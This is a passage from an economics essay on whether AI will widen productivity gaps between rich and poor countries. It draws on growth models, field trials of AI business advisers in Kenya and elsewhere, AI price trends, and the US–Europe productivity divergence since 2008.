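Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected to a draft of the post because many poor countries never complete the adoption curve. Large parts of the world still lack full electricity supply or effective use of computers, two generations after rich countries had them. Mali followed a different path from Britain's, rather than the same path with a delay. The few countries that did catch up mostly began by using low wages to make goods for export, then reinvested the earnings in machinery. Andersen argued that if AI automates that low-wage work, it could close this route out of poverty.

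Latham-Proença conceded that it is "probably too optimistic" to assume that every follower country eventually gets the same boost. Conflict, weak institutions or poor infrastructure could leave a country with a permanently lower share of its tasks automated. He kept the simpler assumption because allowing for lower limits would add parameters to the model and only strengthen his conclusion.

Whether a friction delays automation or caps it matters more than this reply suggests. With a fixed lag, the ratio of the leader's income to a poorer country's rises for 25 years and then stays constant. If the poorer country instead stopped at half of the tasks while the leader automated all of them, it would grow at about 8% a year against the leader's 18%, and the leader's relative income would double roughly every seven years for as long as those rates lasted.

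Latham-Proença's scenario assumes that machines learn to do most physical work, from cooking to construction. His larger concession is that his main point would become "much less important" if AI automated only office work. Growth in the leading economies would then level off early, and poorer countries, with their many young workers, could specialise in making goods for export. Andersen's worry about export industries also depends on robots that can do physical work such as sewing clothes.

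The model stops after 25 years, and Latham-Proença sketches four possibilities for what could happen next. If growth stays high everywhere, the fivefold gap persists. If AI's boost fades, followers still benefit from it after the leaders have slowed, and the gap closes. If the leaders' growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening, and some countries might use their lead to gain lasting dominance. If poorer countries grow faster than the leaders, the gap closes while everyone is growing fast. He thinks this last outcome would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, not from machines that must be bought.

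### Frictions that keep firms from adopting

Machines and wages drive the lag in Latham-Proença's model. Acemoglu and colleagues leave machines out of theirs altogether and look at why firms choose to adopt new techniques, which may suit AI that arrives as software better than AI that arrives as robots. A firm in a poorer country spends money trying to adopt a product or technique from the world frontier. If it succeeds, it earns a profit from it. Since each success gets cheaper the further behind a country is, the country stops falling behind at the distance where adoption just pays for itself. That distance gives its long-run position:

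*q* = [θ × β × π / (Γ × (ρ + *g*))]^(1/ε)

Here *q* is the country's technology as a fraction of the frontier's, and *g* is the frontier's growth rate. The profit from one new product is π, the cost of trying to adopt is Γ, and ρ measures how impatient people are. The last symbol, ε, measures how much easier copying gets as a country falls further behind. The formula holds four frictions:

- **Weak absorptive capacity** lowers θ, the ease with which firms take in foreign techniques. Poor schooling and poor management both do this.
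- **Distorted institutions** lower β, the chance that a firm keeps its profits instead of losing them to corruption or expropriation.
- **Ill-fitting technology** makes each attempt at adoption less likely to succeed, however far behind the country is.
- **Credit frictions** add the lender's costs of monitoring borrowers to ρ + *g*, the interest rate at which firms discount future profits.

The effects of the frictions multiply. With ε at 1.1, the value Acemoglu and colleagues use to illustrate the model, halving a country's absorptive capacity leaves it at 53% of the position it would otherwise have reached. Halving the security of its profits as well leaves it at 28%.

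Faster frontier growth also leaves followers further behind. In the same illustration, where the frontier grows at 1.5% a year and ρ is 1%, a follower would settle at 39% of its previous relative position if frontier growth rose to 6%. Interest rates are higher in a fast-growing world, so the future profits from adopting a technique are worth less today, and a country has to be further behind before adoption is profitable.

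But if credit works well, every follower falls by the same proportion, so two poor countries with different institutions would both drop further behind America without moving further apart from each other. Faster growth at the frontier widens the gap between leaders and followers in both models, but in the copying formula of the first section it widens the gap more for countries with heavier frictions.

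Of the frictions they discuss, Acemoglu and colleagues connect ill-fitting technology most directly to AI. Their clearest example is seeds. Plant breeders in rich countries develop varieties that resist local pests, and farmers elsewhere, who face different pests, are much less likely to adopt them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that such mismatches explain up to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. If AI companies design their models to save on what is scarce in rich economies, the models may do less for countries where other things are scarce.

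One variation on the model comes close to Andersen's objection. If countries very far behind lose much of their ability to absorb new techniques, some countries keep pace with the frontier from some distance, while others settle far lower or fall further behind without limit. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this as a possible extension but don't estimate how far behind a country would have to be before it loses that ability.

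The evidence for the model consists of correlations. Countries with a stronger rule of law, better management and more credit have higher productivity. In high-income countries, manufacturers that survive past 26 years are on average more than ten times as large as when they started, while in low-income countries they are only about twice as large. This fits the idea that workers in poor countries move slowly to better firms. In each case, causation could also run partly the other way, since richer countries can afford better courts and schools.

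Institutions may also change in response to AI. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) compares AI to the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's people and made labour scarce. In western Europe, lords let wages rise and feudalism weakened, while in the east they used their power to hold wages down and serfdom hardened. Nagar and Eaves expect AI to magnify small differences between countries in a similar way, and more strongly the faster it improves and the fewer countries control it. This is an argument from analogy, but it suggests that treating frictions as fixed could understate the divergence.

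### Estimates for the next ten years

Economists at international institutions have estimated how unequal the gains from AI will be over the coming decade, and their figures are far smaller than Latham-Proença's. They assume that AI will help with some tasks rather than do nearly all of them.

OECD economists estimate a country's productivity gain from AI by multiplying three factors: how much AI improves the tasks it can do, the share of the economy's work those tasks make up, and the share of firms that use it. If AI raised productivity by 30% in half of all work, and 40% of firms used it, national productivity would rise by about 6%. If only 10% of firms used it, the gain would be 1.5%. The OECD's projections generally assume that AI will spread about as fast as computers and the internet did, and on that basis Italy and Japan would gain about half as much as the United States.

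Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, apply the same framework to low- and lower-middle-income countries but produce few estimates of their own. They cite projections of only 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year for countries short of the skills, infrastructure and finance that AI needs. The figures are low because the projections assume that only firms in leading countries will integrate AI deeply within ten years. Poor countries have some advantages, including a young workforce and the chance to learn from others, but Chaar and colleagues expect missing electricity, low literacy and the cost of AI to outweigh them. They find no clear evidence that AI helps less with a given task in a poor country, so the disadvantage comes from who can use AI and what kinds of work there are to do.

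*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) models how AI's gains spread through imports and exports among OECD and G20 countries. In its central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Over ten years, the gap between the top and bottom of that range grows to about 9% of income.

A country that adopts little AI still gains when other countries' AI makes its imports cheaper. But it loses export sales to countries that have cut their costs, especially if it specialises in industries where AI helps a lot. Filippucci and colleagues conclude that cheaper imports bring moderate gains, but that a country must adopt AI itself to stay competitive. Latham-Proença, whose model leaves out trade, similarly expects AI-driven growth to raise demand for poorer countries' minerals and tourism, but doubts that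 it would make an Ethiopian garment factory more viable.

Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements estimate that generative AI's short-run boost to annual growth is on average 0.6 percentage points larger in advanced economies than in Cambodia, which gained least, and 0.4 points larger in emerging economies than in Cambodia. The difference between advanced and emerging economies comes from what countries produce, not from the quality of their institutions. The researchers raised every country's preparedness for AI by the same amount, then weighted the results by the size of its industries. Luxembourg gains most, largely because of its banks, and Norway does poorly because of its oil and mining.

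Their evidence on frictions is that AI-exposed industries grew faster in well-prepared countries. A one-standard-deviation rise in preparedness was associated with a growth advantage of about two percentage points for highly exposed industries over barely exposed ones. But two points is a lot to attribute to tools that were so new at the time, and well-prepared countries may have had fast-growing finance and software industries for other reasons. Their measure also treats each industry as being as exposed to AI everywhere as it is in America, so a bank in Nepal counts the same as a bank in New York.

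### Turning access into productivity

AI models could reach every country quickly without narrowing the gaps in productivity. Imam and Temple argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that poorer countries will mainly lack the ability to turn cheap AI into higher output, rather than access to AI. They support this by tracking how often countries have escaped low productivity in the past.

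They sorted countries into four groups by total factor productivity relative to the United States and counted how many changed groups in each five-year period. They did the same for physical capital per worker, such as machinery, and for human capital, meaning the workforce's skills and schooling. About 11% of the countries in the lowest productivity group left it in each period. At that rate, a country would wait 44 years on average to leave. The equivalent wait was 32 years for human capital and 16 years for physical capital. Poor countries have found it easier to accumulate capital and skills than to use them more productively.

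Countries with more schooling left the lowest productivity group sooner. Those in the upper half for human capital took 28 years on average, and those in the lower half took 79. Imam and Temple do not claim that schooling was the cause, because better-schooled countries also started out richer and closer to the group's upper boundary. With controls for exact starting productivity and income, human capital no longer predicted which countries would cross that boundary, though it still predicted faster growth in relative productivity. Imam and Temple interpret human capital as a marker for a wider set of strengths that includes management, finance and capable government.

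They then ask how AI might change these waits:

| Scenario | Average wait to leave the lowest group | Share of countries in the lowest group after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues | 44 years | 48% |
| AI helps countries at every level move up | 29 years | 34% |
| AI mainly helps countries that are already capable | 59 years | 55% |

In the last scenario, AI spreads worldwide but leaves more countries stuck at the bottom than the past pattern would have, because the frontier moves away from them. Imam and Temple chose the size of AI's effect in each scenario themselves, so the figures illustrate possible outcomes rather than forecast them. They argue that AI will narrow the gaps only if it makes it cheaper to learn, adapt and check new methods where firms and institutions are weakest.

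## The view that capable AI will overcome the frictions

Optimists expect AI to meet Imam and Temple's condition that it must make learning cheaper where firms are weakest. Steam engines and computers needed engineers and managers, whom many firms and countries lacked. AI can do part of an engineer's or manager's work itself, so it may supply some of the expertise that earlier technologies required.

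The optimistic case combines five mechanisms, any of which could fail even if the others work. AI could supply missing expertise, take over whole jobs without much reorganisation, arrive through new firms when old ones refuse to change, become cheap enough for everyone, and make bad rules so costly that governments drop them.

### Advice and expertise for firms that lack it

Small firms in poor countries can gain a lot from good advice. In a randomised trial with 930 Ugandan entrepreneurs, those paired with volunteer marketing professionals earned monthly profits 35.8% higher than the control group (Nordqvist 2026, *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment*). A volunteer can help only a few firms at a time, but one AI model could advise every shopkeeper in Uganda in a day.

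Early research raised hopes that such advice would help the weakest most. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) cites six studies in which AI mainly helped less knowledgeable workers, including customer support staff, writers and programmers. If firms followed the same pattern, weaker firms would catch up with stronger ones.

Capable AI did not overcome the frictions in a randomised trial in Kenya. The trial ran from May to November 2023 and recruited 640 small business owners, in trades from food to car washes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Some owners got a business assistant built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. The assistant made owners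 who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it.

So the assistant supplied ideas but not the judgement to choose among them, which may be what struggling owners lacked most. Models are far better now than in 2023, and an adviser that rarely made a bad suggestion would leave less to the owner's judgement, but researchers haven't yet shown that this is enough to help struggling owners. The International Labour Organization runs a business adviser on WhatsApp, mainly in Kenya. By July 2026, 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it, or about 76 each, but Tsipursky (2026), in *Africa’s Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count*, notes that these figures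 measure engagement, not profit. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing trial that will measure sales, profits and quality of management, with a final survey in 2027.

That long follow-up matters because the effects of advice can fade. In another randomised study in Kenya, business lessons by text message improved owners' knowledge and management at first, but the gains had disappeared a year after the launch (Nordqvist, 2026, *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded*). An assistant that answers an owner's own questions might hold attention longer than a fixed course.

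Results look better where somebody else has already worked out how to use the AI. Nordqvist (2026) found in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* that small sellers who adopted a Chinese shopping platform's built-in AI tools had monthly sales 51.6% higher than similar sellers who didn't, and the smallest gained most in proportion. The study matched sellers rather than assigning the tools at random, so part of the difference may be that adopters were more ambitious to begin with. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) has stronger evidence that the tools themselves can work. In randomised experiments at a large online retailer, AI raised sales in several of the seven workflows the company had picked for it.

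Firms gain from finding the right uses for AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for it and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. This supports the optimists' view, because such information is easy to spread and an AI could deliver it. But the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the experiment probably widened the gap between the best startups and the others.

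Some of this knowledge also spreads only when the people who have it change jobs. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, followed AI specialists as they moved among 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. Hiring them raised a company's productivity substantially if they came from firms that had few layers of management and often ran quick experiments, and hardly at all otherwise. Companies in a country with few such firms therefore have few of these specialists to hire.

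### AI that does whole jobs

A tool changes how a person works, so somebody has to redesign the work around it. An AI that did a whole job could take a person's place without the organisation changing, reading the same emails and reporting to the same manager. If the AI could also digitise paper records, an accounting firm wouldn't have to do that before adopting it. Even badly run firms manage to hire staff, so they could adopt AI in much the same way.

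Ide and Talamàs compare AI that only advises with AI that can also work alone. In their model, people who know less do routine work and pass hard problems to experts. Suppose a junior can solve three problems in ten, an expert nine, and an AI eight. If the AI only advises, the junior can solve eight, but the expert does no better. If it can also work alone, it takes over routine work and competes with the junior, while the expert can oversee many copies of it.

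The economy produces more with autonomous AI than with AI that only assists people, but the most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomy. This may explain why the early studies, which mostly tested AI as an assistant, found that it narrowed gaps between workers. If firms responded as workers do, a shift from assistants to autonomous agents would raise output but weaken the levelling effect that the optimists hope for. The effect would weaken less if AI were as good as today's experts, because the least knowledgeable people would also benefit from cheap help with hard problems.

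Firms in this model also reorganise a great deal, as experts switch from helping juniors to overseeing machines and some people move into jobs they didn't do before. Autonomous AI would therefore fit into firms as they are now only if those firms settled for less than they could get from it.

AI also cannot yet do every whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the research group tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Small error rates add up over a long job. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99^20). Someone using AI as a tool might notice the mistake, but an employer who had handed over the whole job might not. Models are improving quickly, so this obstacle could shrink within a few years.

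Managers must also be willing to hand work over to AI. Antoine Buteau's *AI Delegation Is a Management Choice, Not a Capability Test* summarises a study of 199 startup founders by Colaiacovo and Koning, which suggests that willingness to delegate matters as much as beliefs about what the models can do. If startup founders hesitate, managers of old firms with anxious staff probably hesitate more. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 11% of S&P 500 companies had integrated AI deeply by 2025, and finds no link between adoption and revenue per employee. However, most of those companies were using earlier and less autonomous systems, so their experience is weak evidence about AI that can do a whole job.

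### New firms in place of old ones

If an old firm won't reorganise, a new one can take its customers. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares American startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms have 25% fewer staff, and managers make up an about 15% smaller share of those staff, yet investors value the two groups about equally. If such firms can grow without many managers, a shortage of managers should hold them back less.

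Giving staff AI tools doesn't seem to produce this result. Antoine Buteau's *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a summary of the same research, explains that startups whose job advertisements named tools such as ChatGPT were no smaller or flatter than others. The small firms were those that had built AI into what they sold. Gamma, for instance, serves millions of users of its presentation software with about 30 employees, because customers make slides directly with the AI. High valuations reflect how much investors expect these firms to produce, though, and investors may be wrong.

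AI also seems to increase the number of new firms. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) finds 20% more startup formation in industries whose work is more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds a smaller effect in the United States, where the most exposed combinations of state and industry gained 6% more startups after ChatGPT's release. Existing startups in those markets cut staff, but jobs at new firms roughly made up for the losses.

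The effect depends on whether people have the skills to use the technology. Gupta and colleagues find the deepest staff cuts at startups whose founders could code. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as “Co-founder”*, studied 12 million Chinese company registrations from 2021 to 2024 and found that the surge in new firms after ChatGPT came in places that already had people with AI skills. Those places gained many small firms, which accounted for 6.0% of all new firms in the country, while fewer large firms started there. Entry of this kind does less for places without those skills.

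New firms need time to change an industry. If firms built around AI produced twice as much per person in the accounting industry from the first section, and took over another 2% of its staff each year, output would rise by 2% of its original level a year, or 20% after a decade. If licences or purchasing rules kept the new firms to a tenth of the staff, the gain would stop at 10% after five years.

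This limit matters most where established firms have the strongest protection. AI makes it cheaper to start a firm, which helps if cost was the obstacle. In online retail, anyone with a laptop and some stock can open a shop, but existing shops already faced competition, so they had good reason to adopt AI themselves. In an industry that requires a scarce licence or ten years of trading, lower start-up costs change very little, even though replacing the protected firms there would bring the largest gains.

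The Chinese data fit this account loosely. Chen (2026), an MIT economist who discussed the study at a webinar, notes that the new firms were more often in retail, business services and online platforms, and less often in construction and manufacturing. But AI is also less useful to a bricklayer than to an online shop, which would produce the same pattern even without any protection.

Customers can sometimes use AI to get around a protected industry without hiring an unlicensed provider. For example, somebody who asks a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement may no longer need a lawyer. This works for advice, but much less well for anything that needs an official signature, such as an audit or a prescription.

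### Falling prices and open models

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year for the past five years. In January 2025, an AI could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of DNA sequencing, which is also famous for falling steeply, dropped only a quarter as fast.

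Such a fall could greatly shorten the delay before poor countries adopt the technology. Latham-Proença's ten-year lag assumes a tenfold cost disadvantage and machine costs that halve every three years. If costs fell 13-fold a year instead, the lag would be only 11 months. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, but is still falling 4.7-fold a year two years after that level first appears. At that rate, the lag would be about 18 months.

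Access to good models also spreads quickly because some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro also launched at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

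The gap depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months on average in the first part of 2026, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Raschka points out that AI companies may also have better models they haven't released. Even so, a few months is much shorter than the years poor countries waited for mobile phones and the internet.

Small open models can also get around missing infrastructure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a mobile signal, because the model runs on the phone.

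But cheap access to last year's AI doesn't guarantee cheap access to the best AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Users of open-weight models also need chips to run them. When Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers after three days (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A company in Malawi that wants to run a large open model has to rent or buy the same chips as a company in Texas, and it probably pays more to borrow.

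The model may also be a small part of the cost of adopting AI. Suppose a clinic spends $100 on an AI system for patient records: $10 on the model and $90 on digitising the records and training the nurses. A 13-fold fall in the model's price saves the clinic only about $9 of the $100. So the 11-month delay applies at best to work that software can do by itself. Robots and power lines aren't getting 13 times cheaper every year, and much of the work in poor countries is physical.

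### A larger prize for changing the rules

Many rules that hold back a technology survive because each person who bears the cost loses only a little, while a small group gains a lot. Suppose a rule requiring a licensed accountant's signature costs two million small businesses $50 a year each and earns 20,000 accountants an extra $3,000 each. Few business owners will campaign over $50, but the accountants will defend the rule.

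Now suppose AI makes everything but the signature nearly free, so that the rule costs each business $1,000 a year in lost savings and earns each accountant $60,000. The accountants will fight harder than before to keep the rule, but two million owners now have a reason to fight against it. The rule costs the owners $2 billion a year in total and earns the accountants $1.2 billion, so a government could abolish it, compensate the accountants in full and leave the owners $800 million a year better off. Governments would also see rival countries growing faster without the rule.

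This is plausible, but recent changes to rules on AI don't clearly support it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against one, which kept access open but didn't remove any existing obstacle. Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a trial that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions for chronic illnesses without a doctor. But Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. A month earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which left states free to write more rules.

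A handful of American decisions suggest that better AI also strengthens the demand for restrictions, though they can't settle the question, and politicians had motives other than economic growth, such as patients' safety. People who expect to lose their jobs have reason to want tighter rules, and some do lose out. In Gupta and colleagues' study, about half of the workers who left AI-exposed startups took around six months longer to find new jobs. In Ide and Talamàs's model, restricting AI to giving advice lowers output but leaves the least knowledgeable people better off, so a government that answers to them could knowingly choose the restriction.

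The mechanism also assumes that the people who would gain from reform can influence the government. In a country where the ruler's relatives own the protected firms, larger potential gains may give them more to protect. Nagar and Eaves's comparison with the Black Death suggests that the same shock can loosen institutions in one place and harden them in another.

### Evidence that would support this view

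The clearest evidence for this view would be weak firms and poor countries catching up with the leaders while their laws, courts and banks stayed the same. Rising output alone wouldn't be enough, because the leaders could be growing faster. Catching up after a reform wouldn't be enough either, because the reform could have contributed as much as AI.

Within a country, industries whose rules haven't changed offer a test. If AI can substitute for good management, the least productive accounting firms should improve faster than the best ones, even where licences still keep newcomers out. If newcomers matter more, they should be winning a growing share of customers in licensed industries as well as in online retail.

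The benchmark for comparisons between countries comes from Imam and Temple, who found that 11% of countries in their lowest productivity group left it in each five-year period. A much higher rate among countries whose schools and courts had not improved would be hard to explain without AI, unless those countries had benefited from a windfall such as higher commodity prices. Establishing such an increase would take at least a decade.

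Trials can give an earlier answer. The Indonesian results are due after 2027, and researchers could repeat the Kenyan experiment with today's models. In the original trial, the weakest business owners lost money by following an AI's advice. If the weakest owners in a repeat gained at least as much as the strongest, and kept the gains for a year or two, the case that AI can replace scarce expertise would be much stronger.

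## What the productivity divergence after 2008 shows

Productivity in rich countries has already diverged once while they were using the same technology. Since the mid-1990s, companies in the United States, Europe and Japan have been able to buy the same information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers, software and internet services. Yet between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose by 88% in the United States and by only 30% in the euro area, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026). If frictions caused that gap, similar ones could make the gains from AI unequal too. But economists have other explanations, including the financial crisis of 2008, a shortage of new ideas, the success of American technology companies and weak investment, and each fits some countries and years better than others.

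### When the gaps opened

Europe was catching up with the United States in output per hour until the mid-1990s. Slides for the conference paper behind the St. Louis Fed's article (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) show that output per hour grew by 30% in Europe between 1980 and 1995, against 21% in the United States. European output per hour then took 30 years to grow by another 30%.

*The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) covers the "market economy", which leaves out government, education, health care and real estate because their output is hard to measure. Between 1995 and 2007, labour productivity growth there sped up in the United States and Britain, slowed in Germany and France, and slowed much more in Italy and Spain.

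Productivity grew slowly almost everywhere from 2008 to 2019. In the median member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, output per hour grew by 2.0% a year from 2001 to 2007 and by 1.0% a year from 2008 to 2019. Fernald and colleagues estimate that US TFP rose by 14% in the 12 years to 2007 and by only 2% in the next 12. Carpinelli, Greco and colleagues (2025) of the Bank of Italy note in *The Great Divide* that the gap between the United States and the euro area narrowed for a while as US growth slowed.

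Britain's productivity gap with the United States widened after 2008. In *Bridging the Gap*, a study for the IMF, Indraccolo (2025) estimates that output per hour grew by 1.8% a year in Britain and 2.1% in the United States from 2000 to 2008. After the crisis, growth slowed to about 0.5% a year in Britain and 1% in the United States. British output per hour went from about 10% below the American level in the early 2000s to about 20% below.

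Since 2020 the United States has sped up again and the euro area has not. Between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2024, output per hour rose by 6.7% in the United States and by 0.9% in the euro area, according to the ECB (2024), the euro area's central bank. Van Ark (2026), in *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, compares output per hour in 2018 and 2025, adjusting for differences in prices between countries:

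| | 2018 (2024 dollars) | 2025 (2024 dollars) | Share of US level, 2018 | Share of US level, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 88 | 102 | 100% | 100% |
| Euro area | 79 | 81 | 90% | 79% |
| United Kingdom | 77 | 78 | 88% | 76% |
| Japan | 57 | 60 | 65% | 59% |
| China | 17 | 23 | 19% | 23% |
| India | 8 | 10 | 9% | 10% |

Japan's productivity has been falling behind for longer, from 73% of the American level in 2000 to 62% in 2024 on the OECD's figures. Poorer countries have had mixed results. South Korea nearly quadrupled its output per hour between 1995 and 2024, and Poland's grew to more than two and a half times its 1995 level. Mexico and Colombia remain far below the OECD average.

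The size of the American lead depends on how economists measure productivity. OECD figures show American output per hour rising by 66% between 1995 and 2024, compared with 88% in Bick and colleagues' figures. The gap is probably due to coverage. Bick and colleagues use a series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose usual productivity figures cover businesses and leave out government, while the OECD counts the whole economy. American productivity grew faster than Europe's by about 1.2 percentage points a year on Bick and colleagues' figures and 0.7 on the OECD's.

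American statisticians also record steeper falls in the price of digital products than their European counterparts do, which raises measured American output. Van Ark reports an alternative series that updates the price comparison between countries every few years. In that series, the euro area has stayed at 80% to 90% of the American level since the early 2000s. He still shares the prevailing view that measurement problems are too small to explain most of the divergence.

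### The financial crisis

The crisis hit all the rich economies at about the same time, and it could have done lasting damage by making it harder for firms to pay for research and new equipment. TFP in Britain, France and Germany peaked in 2007, as this explanation would predict.

American TFP peaked too early for the financial crisis to explain the slowdown. Fernald and colleagues date the peak to the first quarter of 2006, almost two years before the recession began. Statistical tests for a sudden break in American productivity growth date it to about the same time, and one dates it to the end of 2004. Professional forecasters had also begun to lower their long-run expectations before the crisis.

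Earlier recessions in rich countries lowered output mostly by reducing employment. Fernald and colleagues cite a study of 18 advanced economies from 1970 to 2014, in which deep recessions left lasting losses of output, jobs and capital but not of output per worker. In developing countries, by contrast, financial crises have tended to lower TFP permanently.

The crisis's effect is harder to judge in Europe. New techniques take time to spread there from America, and the IMF has estimated that changes in American TFP reach Europe after three or four years. An American slowdown in about 2005 would therefore have reached Europe in about 2008 even without the financial crisis. Fernald and colleagues concede that European data can hardly distinguish a delayed American slowdown from the effects of the crisis, and they don't rule out that the crisis did extra harm in particular countries.

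The crisis probably did the most harm in Britain. Finance added a great deal to British productivity growth before 2008 and reduced it afterwards. Indraccolo attributes much of Britain's slowdown relative to America to this reversal, but the Bank of England, using a longer period and revised data, found a smaller role for finance. Some of the growth before 2008 was unsustainable because heavy borrowing had inflated banks' profits and recorded output, so its loss doesn't show that British firms became worse at using technology.

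### A shortage of new ideas

Fernald and colleagues put most weight on a slowdown in technological progress. On this account, computers and the internet gave rich countries an exceptional boost that lasted about ten years and ended in the mid-2000s. There is also evidence from other research that progress was already becoming harder. For example, it has taken more and more researchers to keep computer chips improving at a constant rate.

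Lashkari and Pearce, in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, studied American manufacturing, where growth in output per hour fell from about 3.5% a year in 1987–2007 to almost nothing in 2010–2022. Spending on research and development (R&D) rose relative to both sales and staff, which suggests firms had not simply stopped trying. Lashkari and Pearce then estimated how much an industry's productivity rises in the four years after it spends more on R&D. The effect was a third to a half smaller when they included the years after 2006. They can't tell whether good ideas had become scarcer or firms had moved on to harder problems, and they cite a competing study that finds ideas are not getting harder to find.

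A shortage of ideas explains why every rich country slowed, but not why some fell behind others. If anything, it should have narrowed the gaps. In the copying formula from the first section, halving the leader's growth from 2% to 1% a year raises the productivity of the follower with light frictions from 80% to 89% of the leader's. The euro area did gain some ground while America was slow. Britain lost ground even though it could draw on the same ideas, so something else must have gone wrong there.

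### American technology companies

A few industries account for a large part of America's lead in productivity growth. Carpinelli and colleagues cite research for the European Commission that excludes the technology sector from both economies. On that basis, productivity growth in the euro area roughly matched America's over the 20 years to 2019 and was faster between 2013 and 2019.

Technology matters less for the gap since 2018. Van Ark compares 57 industries in the United States and the euro area between 2018 and 2025. Over that period, private-sector output per hour grew by 2.4% a year in the United States and 0.3% in the euro area. Producers of digital hardware and services account for more than a third of that difference, but make up only 12% of the private sector in the United States and 8% in the euro area. In computer programming and related services, output per hour grew by 10.3%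 a year in the United States and 1.5% in the euro area.

Close to 40% of the difference comes from retail and wholesale, professional services and administrative services, which mostly buy technology rather than make it. Only about a fifth of the total gap reflects the mix of industries. With America's mix but its own growth rate in each industry, the euro area would have grown 0.4 percentage points a year faster.

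The American lead in writing software is weak evidence that European firms use software badly, though it may reflect other frictions, such as the difficulty of raising money for a young technology company. Van Ark reports that venture capital funds invested €89 billion in the European Union between 2014 and 2023, and more than €1,000 billion in the United States. The gap in retailing and business services is better evidence of frictions in using technology, although American retailers may also have gained from things unrelated to technology, such as stronger demand.

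### Weak investment

Fernald and colleagues regard the sharp fall in business investment after 2007 in many countries as mainly a symptom of slow growth rather than a cause. A firm whose productivity is growing slowly needs fewer new machines, so investment falls when TFP growth does. If weak investment had been the cause, countries should have ended up with too little capital for their output. Instead, capital grew relative to output and, in most of the countries they studied, contributed more to labour productivity after 2007 than before.

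Investment seems to explain the earlier gap better. Older data suggested that Germany and France had missed much of the productivity gain from ICT. Later revisions put TFP growth between 1995 and 2007 at 1.3% a year in the United States, 1.1% in Germany and Britain, and 0.9% in France. A 2009 version of the same database had put Germany's at 0.7%. On the newer figures, northern Europe got most of the ICT boost. Labour productivity still slowed in both Germany and France, mainly because German firms added less capital per worker and the skills and experience of the French workforce improved less. The argument that frictions kept Europe from benefiting from ICT therefore applies much better to Italy and Spain than to Germany and France.

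After the pandemic, capital per hour worked rose above its earlier trend in the United States but not in Germany or Italy, so investment may explain part of the latest gap as well. Britain's shortfall is in intangible capital, such as software, patents and research results. At listed companies, intangible capital grew by about 4% a year in both Britain and America before the crisis, then by 3% a year in America and 1% in Britain. By 2019 Britain had less of it than when the crisis began. Indraccolo suggests that this slowed British innovation. But firms that see few chances to grow also have less reason to buy software or pay for research, so causation may run in both directions.

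### The test of British misallocation

Of all these studies, Indraccolo's bears most directly on frictions, because it separates two ways in which a country can fall behind. Its firms may improve slowly, or its workers may be in the wrong firms. He splits the productivity of a whole economy as follows:

total productivity = productivity of the average firm + gain from better firms being larger

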